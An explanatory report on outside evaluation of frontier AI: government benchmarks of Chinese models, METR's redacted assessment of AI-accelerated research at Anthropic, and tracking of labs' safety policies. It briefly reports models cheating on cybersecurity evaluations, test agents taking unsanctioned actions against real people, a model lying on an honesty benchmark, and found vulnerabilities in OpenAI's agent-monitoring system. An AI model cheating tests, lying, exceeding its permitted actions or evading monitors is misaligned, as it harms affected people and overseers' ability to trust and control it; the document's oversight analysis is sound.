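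Academics often test old models, which limits their work as a separate source of evidence on frontier progress. Gringras and Salahshoor examined papers evaluating language models and found that in the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind the leader on Epoch's index at the time of testing. Only 18% of the papers they read in full gave a testing date. For the 746 papers that gave one and used a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the larger figure may be partly due to guessed dates.

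### A government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Government institutes can test newer models than most academics can, and they don't need money from companies or donors. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation that placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

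CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a formula much like Epoch's:

**chance of success = σ(θ − δ)**

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of a task. Unlike Epoch's version, this formula has no slope and uses single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. CAISI gives each field equal weight and converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap is a 14-fold difference in odds, so on a task that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving, DeepSeek's model should succeed about 7% of the time.

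The size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Developer of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Academic researchers | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | CAISI | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | OpenAI | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (coding) | CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | ARC Prize Foundation | 79% | 63% | 46% |
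| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | CAISI | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was level with American models only two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so the dispute is mainly about which tests to use. The gap is widest on the last three benchmarks in the table, which DeepSeek's report did not include. DeepSeek may have tuned its model for well-known tests, or those tests may be too easy to separate strong models, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

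CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also ran the model on cloud computers it controlled and kept PortBench private. This makes the evaluation a real second source, but not a fully independent one. OpenAI developed two of the nine benchmarks, including one on which CAISI compared OpenAI's models with DeepSeek's, and CAISI runs its agents with Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute.

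### Comparing estimates of the open-weight gap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds figures for a model from another Chinese company. The model's lags in the table are based on the release dates of the American models it matched.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
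|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The Epoch figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK figure comes from AISI's list of its research. Three organizations using at least partly different tests all put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, which is better corroboration than most claims about AI progress have.

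Open-weight models could be fewer months behind the frontier yet further behind in ability. AISI found that the gap in months had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, but also that frontier models' progress on its cybersecurity tasks had become faster. If the frontier's doubling time fell from eight months to four, a lag that shrank from eight months to five would grow from one doubling to 1.25.

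### What the UK institute publishes

AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested more than 30 models since November 2023. It shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies until December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* then combined two years of testing in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the results as aggregated. Aggregated results are enough to show broad trends, but outsiders can't recalculate them as easily as they can METR's.

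AISI's later work on its own set of cybersecurity tasks supports METR's finding of rapid growth. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. But AISI has also shown that letting agents use more computation changes how fast the frontier appears to move, and it found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations.

Companies give AISI access voluntarily. AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has also paid Epoch for a study of AI researchers' predictions, so the government and nonprofit trackers aren't completely separate. AISI published an account of its own embarrassing failure, in which agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show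 whether ministers would let AISI publish a result that embarrassed them.

### Political control in the United States

CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the latest ones allow testing before and after a model's release. Companies often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. This access lets CAISI learn more about what a model can do, but the public can't repeat tests on versions it can't use.

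The center's mandate favors the United States. Its tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (the center's new name), include evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A finding that Chinese models lag suits that mandate, but the center has also reported findings that don't, such as that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

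The center's leadership and its freedom to publish have both been unstable. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the director's job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports while the government carried out the order. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the center publish where possible.

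In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials also told the Associated Press that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's.

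"Stopped" is too strong, because NIST's list of publications includes three reports from after the June order: assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a joint study with AISI of Kimi K3. All three concern Chinese models, so perhaps the pause never covered foreign models, or perhaps officials made exceptions. The reports include some scores for American models as a comparison, but they don't give the center's full view of the newest American models.

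One of Costa's suggestions, a fixed panel of open-weight models, would avoid much of this dependence on permission. METR, Epoch, AISI and the US center could each run the same 30 or so models on their own tasks, and run them again whenever the tasks changed. Anyone can download the models, so no company could withdraw them. The panel would give evaluators enough shared models to link old and new versions of a test, and would add METR horizons to models that already have compute estimates. It would still leave out the newest closed models, which outsiders can test only with the companies' cooperation.

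## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Anthropic let them examine information that outsiders normally have to guess. They published their assessment on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

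*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had never released and could ask researchers how to interpret them. It also learned when models had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, though, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment is therefore an outside analysis of Anthropic's evidence, with no new tests of the models. Halfway through the work, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this question.

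### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose in two periods:

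**acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025**

Multiplying the result by twelve gives the number of months the same progress would have taken at the old rate.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 | 18–34 |
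| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
| With all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | About 24 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing the assumed distribution produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. AECI alone is therefore not enough to rule out a very small acceleration.

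The estimate also depends on the earlier rate. Suppose the index rose by 1 point a month in the first period and 1.9 points a month in the second. If Anthropic's normal pace before AI made much difference was really 1.3 points a month, the acceleration would be about 1.5 times, not 1.9. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own models are the better guide to its progress. *Over eight months of progress in two* had raised nearly the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

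Another problem is that models are reaching the ceiling of more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. If AECI overestimates the difficulty of its hardest tests, as Epoch's index tends to, recent progress will look faster than it was. METR's comparison could also falsely detect acceleration, as Ho and colleagues' test often did, if anyone chose October 2025 as the dividing line after seeing the scores.

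Access helped most with the newest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. A skeptic could still argue this from public models alone. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. This increase is small, but the private scores made a lasting change of pace more plausible.

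Mowshowitz writes that the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These expectations are some evidence against a suspicion readers may have, that METR's worries about losing control of AI biased it toward finding fast progress.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. The estimate is subjective because no index measures causes.

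METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said they used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that people now tried far more ideas with AI's help.

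METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, respondents said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole could still have sped up much less. If half the time needed to improve a model went on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on training runs that AI can't shorten, a 100-day project would take about 54 days, which is a little less than twice as fast.

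To use METR's 80% in a forecast, a forecaster must decide how the causes of faster progress combine. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before. If the causes add, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and AI speeds up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. If the causes multiply, AI's factor is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74, and the other causes contribute a factor of about 1.15. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7. Even if the 80% is exactly right, METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 put AI's factor anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 if the causes multiply.

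Most of this speedup comes from AI helping people. METR judged that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic didn't need METR's consent, but METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Combined with the published findings, it leaves readers with this picture:

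| Subject | What readers can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | AECI estimates | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Causes | The guess of 80% for AI | Separate figures for each stage of training |
| Bottlenecks | METR's general conclusion | The details behind it |
| Future models | No forecasts | Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results |

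Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Estimates of it would help separate the effects of better research from those of bigger training runs, so losing these estimates makes METR's account of the causes much harder to check.

The missing details about bottlenecks matter most for forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of chips, data or time for experiments could slow progress sharply, and readers have to trust that METR checked for the right bottlenecks. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment either when writing *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

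The full evidence might not have settled the question. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. But other researchers with access to it might have found interpretations or mistakes that METR missed. Outsiders have repeatedly done so with METR's time horizon chart because its data and code are public.

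Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up.

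Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since competitors would like to know which changes to its training worked best. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because a redaction that could slow a dangerous race can also protect its business. Readers can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

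Some of the evidence could be checked without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that Congress ask for the full assessment. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis, which would test METR's judgement as well as its calculations. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and in October 2026 was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face.

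### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report on its own models, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and internal systems, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes. It also said that its research was going much faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

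Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR's own calculation for one of the leading indicators in the private version gave 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

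The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate, but it was also compatible with a factor of 1.2. Readers could not have known that Anthropic thought it was so close to the threshold, or that it might already have crossed it.

The number 2 matters because of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra describes the July 2026 version, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" with two conditions:

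- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before going public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

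Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. In Benzinga's account, Anthropic's public statement compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's estimates for October put that ratio at about 1.7, so "not yet" would still have been right. The policy instead compares total progress with an earlier rate, and METR's central estimate of that ratio is about 2.

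Even that doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold, because METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had a faster qualifying period, the ratio would be lower. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its baseline period and the rate for that period.

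### Earlier reviews and their terms

In May 2026, METR criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

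METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and prepared a second review for the revised version, but it published both reviews and recommended the original. This kept Anthropic's first version, and METR's objections to it, on the record.

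Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

The terms of the two most recent assessments differed more sharply:

| | August report on misalignment | Assessment of research acceleration |
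|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic therefore removed nothing when it had the broader rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed no conclusions. The later team saw far more of what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, because there is little to redact in a report by an evaluator who saw little confidential information.

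Redactions were also less of a problem in a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR reported no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The pilot examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside the companies. Evidence about that may be embarrassing, but it is probably less useful to a competitor than details of how a company trains its models.

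### Google's account of its own progress

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the company's AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the evidence was that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

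Google and Anthropic may have had different experiences. But Google chose the index, the period and the explanation for the result that didn't fit. No outside evaluator is known to have examined Google's internal data on this question in the way METR examined Anthropic's. METR's *Updates*, which lists its publications up to 5 November, includes no such assessment of Google. Google took part in METR's earlier pilot, but the pilot did not measure the speed of Google's research.

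In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI's contribution may have grown since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the company's report. An outside team with access to the index and the people behind it could investigate both possibilities.

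### METR's money and its dependence on goodwill

METR doesn't need money from the companies it assesses. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

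Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported both METR and Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute funds METR, works with it and publishes its own measurements of the same models. METR also employs Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the paper behind the Epoch index on which Anthropic based AECI. These ties are another reason not to count METR, Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute as fully separate sources, though they don't make the results wrong.

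METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Donations can't replace that access, so an evaluator could soften its criticism without any company asking it to. In this case, METR did publish its criticism, along with a finding that Anthropic's August report had been less informative than it could have been.

Anthropic has promised more outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It also says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses. But these commitments don't entitle METR to another visit, because Anthropic can meet them with a different evaluator. Access can also shrink during an assessment, as METR's missing check on computing power shows.

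Job prospects also tie evaluators to the companies they assess. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The precaution was sensible, but on a team equivalent to only two and a half people, one member can strongly influence which questions the team asks. A waiting period before evaluators could take such a job, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, would reduce the temptation to favor a prospective employer.

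### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on company employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

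The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to the manner of communicating with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The accounts conflict over OpenAI's motive, but parts of both could be true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR could still share information that company policy doesn't allow them to share. To judge whether that happened, outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and any permission the researchers had. Either way, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions.

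On 22 October, after the dismissals, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. The exercise covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it provides little evidence of how freely OpenAI employees have talked to METR since October.

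An access agreement could protect these conversations by stating which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may share and who decides in doubtful cases. It could also require the company to tell the evaluator if it disciplines anyone for these conversations. METR could then report publicly that this had happened, even if the company kept the details confidential.

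## Tracking changes to AI companies' safety policies

METR could study Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic allowed it. Safety frameworks are public, so anyone can compare versions and check a company's conduct against its framework without the company's permission. Trackers that do this rely on far less information than METR had.

Most of the frameworks were published after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. Four more made the same promise later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. METR has a stake in the idea, since it proposed such policies in 2023.

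### How a policy tracker works

A tracker follows four steps:

1. Save a dated copy of every version, along with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Changing even one character changes the hash, so readers can confirm that nobody has altered the copy.
2. Compare each version with the previous one and mark the differences.
3. Classify each difference, for example as editorial, clarifying, stricter or looser.
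4. Set the changes beside the dates of model releases and the reports that companies publish with them.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that sells alerts about policy changes for $19 a month, shows how the first two steps can go wrong. In July 2026 it reported that OpenAI had changed one of the eight sentences in its Frontier Governance Framework. The change was only to a list of related articles, and ConductAtlas correctly rated it minor. But the eight sentences evidently came from the web page that announces the framework. The framework is a separate document, which OpenAI could have rewritten completely without changing that page.

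The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded in early 2024, runs two trackers. Watchtower records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The Seoul Tracker checks five components of the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not delivered all five components by the February 2025 deadline.

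The Midas Project relies on donations from the public, and most of the people in its campaigns are volunteers. Companies can't withdraw its access to public documents, but they can pressure it in other ways. OpenAI subpoenaed the group during its legal fight with Elon Musk, and an OpenAI executive suggested that the timing of the group's founding raised questions. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, replied that it had never taken money from Musk. Futurism reports that, according to Johnston, insurers later refused to cover the group because of news coverage of the case.

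The Midas Project also campaigns against some of the conduct it tracks, and it helped organize an open letter to OpenAI that more than 10,000 people signed. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the group's newsletter, is the fullest summary of its recent cases. Because this summary comes from the group making the accusations, the companies' replies and the original documents also matter.

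### Did the text change?

Outsiders can confidently identify changes to a safety policy if they have both versions. Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on risk reports, outside review and a safety roadmap, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

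Anthropic publishes a list of the versions of its safety policy, which trackers can't usually count on. The list includes redlines, copies with the changes marked, for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has none for version 3.0, the most important revision, so readers have to make their own comparison. A redline might not have helped much, because the rewrite was so thorough that most of the text would show as changed.

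Anthropic has also been revising the policy more often. It issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about 34 days apart on average. A claim that Anthropic "broke its policy" therefore needs a version number. For example, the threshold for faster AI research that Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed comes from the July version.

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the requirements of California's AI safety law, SB 53, which took effect shortly afterward. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding protections attached to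 them. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause two months later, it changed the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, not the legally required framework.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and praised it for leaving developers free to choose how they carry out their safety measures. Using separate documents is a legitimate use of that freedom, but it means a court would no longer enforce the most detailed promises. A tracker has to cover both documents to show this change.

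### Was the text followed?

This is harder because the answer may depend on what the text means or on tests that only the company has seen. The cases of xAI, OpenAI and Google range from fairly clear to impossible for outsiders to settle.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually precise limit. Gallagher reports that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it works as an agent, as coding models do.

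Gallagher then describes the 49% score of a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, as an "honesty rate" just below the threshold. He must mean a dishonesty rate, because the limit is on lying, and a model that was honest 49% of the time could have lied up to 51% of the time, which would break the rule. The 71.9% score of Grok Code Fast 1 must also be a dishonesty rate. If it were an honesty rate, the model could have lied at most 28.1% of the time, and xAI would have had no reason to argue for an exception.

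On that reading, Grok Code Fast 1 clearly exceeded the limit and Grok 4.1 Thinking narrowly met it. The second result means little, because on a test with 1,000 questions, a model whose true lying rate is 50% would score 49% or lower more than a quarter of the time by chance.

xAI did leave itself some room. In a passage that METR quotes, it introduces its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". Even so, the case is the clearest of the three because xAI named a test and a number. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that most companies' thresholds still lack numbers. Those companies are harder to catch, so a tracker that only counts violations would make xAI look worse than a company that had promised nothing definite.

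OpenAI's case depends on a few words in a table in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table describes what a model with "High" cybersecurity capability could do, the risks that follow and the safeguards it requires. One safeguard is protection against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, before large-scale use inside the company. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without all of those protections.

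OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the protections only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It promised to make this explicit in a future version of the framework.

The framework gives each side some support:

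| Part of the framework | What it contains | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Risk column | Links the danger of a model evading OpenAI's controls to long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Heading of the safeguards column | Calls the safeguards "risk-specific" | OpenAI |
| Safeguards column | Requires misalignment protections and doesn't mention autonomy | Critics |
| Separate table on long-range autonomy | Already proposes a misalignment report for models with High capability in any tracked category | Critics |

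The last row matters because OpenAI's interpretation would make the disputed line mostly repeat a requirement from elsewhere in the framework. The critics' reading therefore seems better, though OpenAI's is possible.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the protections were unnecessary only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. It gave the model the High cybersecurity rating because it couldn't rule that level out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. CAISI, the US government's testing center, had early access to the model and saw it make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. This is a reason to doubt that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though it isn't proof, since people set the tasks.

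OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for the kind of report the protections call for. So if the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI has nearly conceded the rest of their case.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with the law and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the test results on autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. California's attorney general declined to say whether there was an investigation, and no authority has publicly decided which side is right.

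The same framework was tested again in August, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. To decide whether OpenAI followed its framework, an outsider would need to know whether a possible Critical rating triggers the halt and whether the stricter security counts as adequate safeguards.

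Whether Google kept its commitment to run new safety evaluations depends on information that only Google has. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, while the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but Google published none with the release.

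Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the then-unannounced 3.1 Pro all along.

The inference is plausible but unproven. The gap between the two scores is an imperfect measure of what changed, because Deep Think uses more computation on each question than the ordinary model. As Gallagher quotes it, Google's commitment was to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. If Google's second answer is true, the company may have kept its commitment, but nobody outside could confirm it. A dated list of evaluations, even without the results, would have made the claim easier to check.

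### Was the change for the worse?

Critics of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy have a strong case if policies are judged by what they prohibit, because Anthropic can now continue in circumstances where it had promised to pause. But the policy may have improved how much the public learns. Anthropic's risk reports have given outsiders such as METR more to examine, even with redactions.

Gallagher quotes two defenses from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other conclusion could force a very expensive slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had always kept the right to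 revise its policy.

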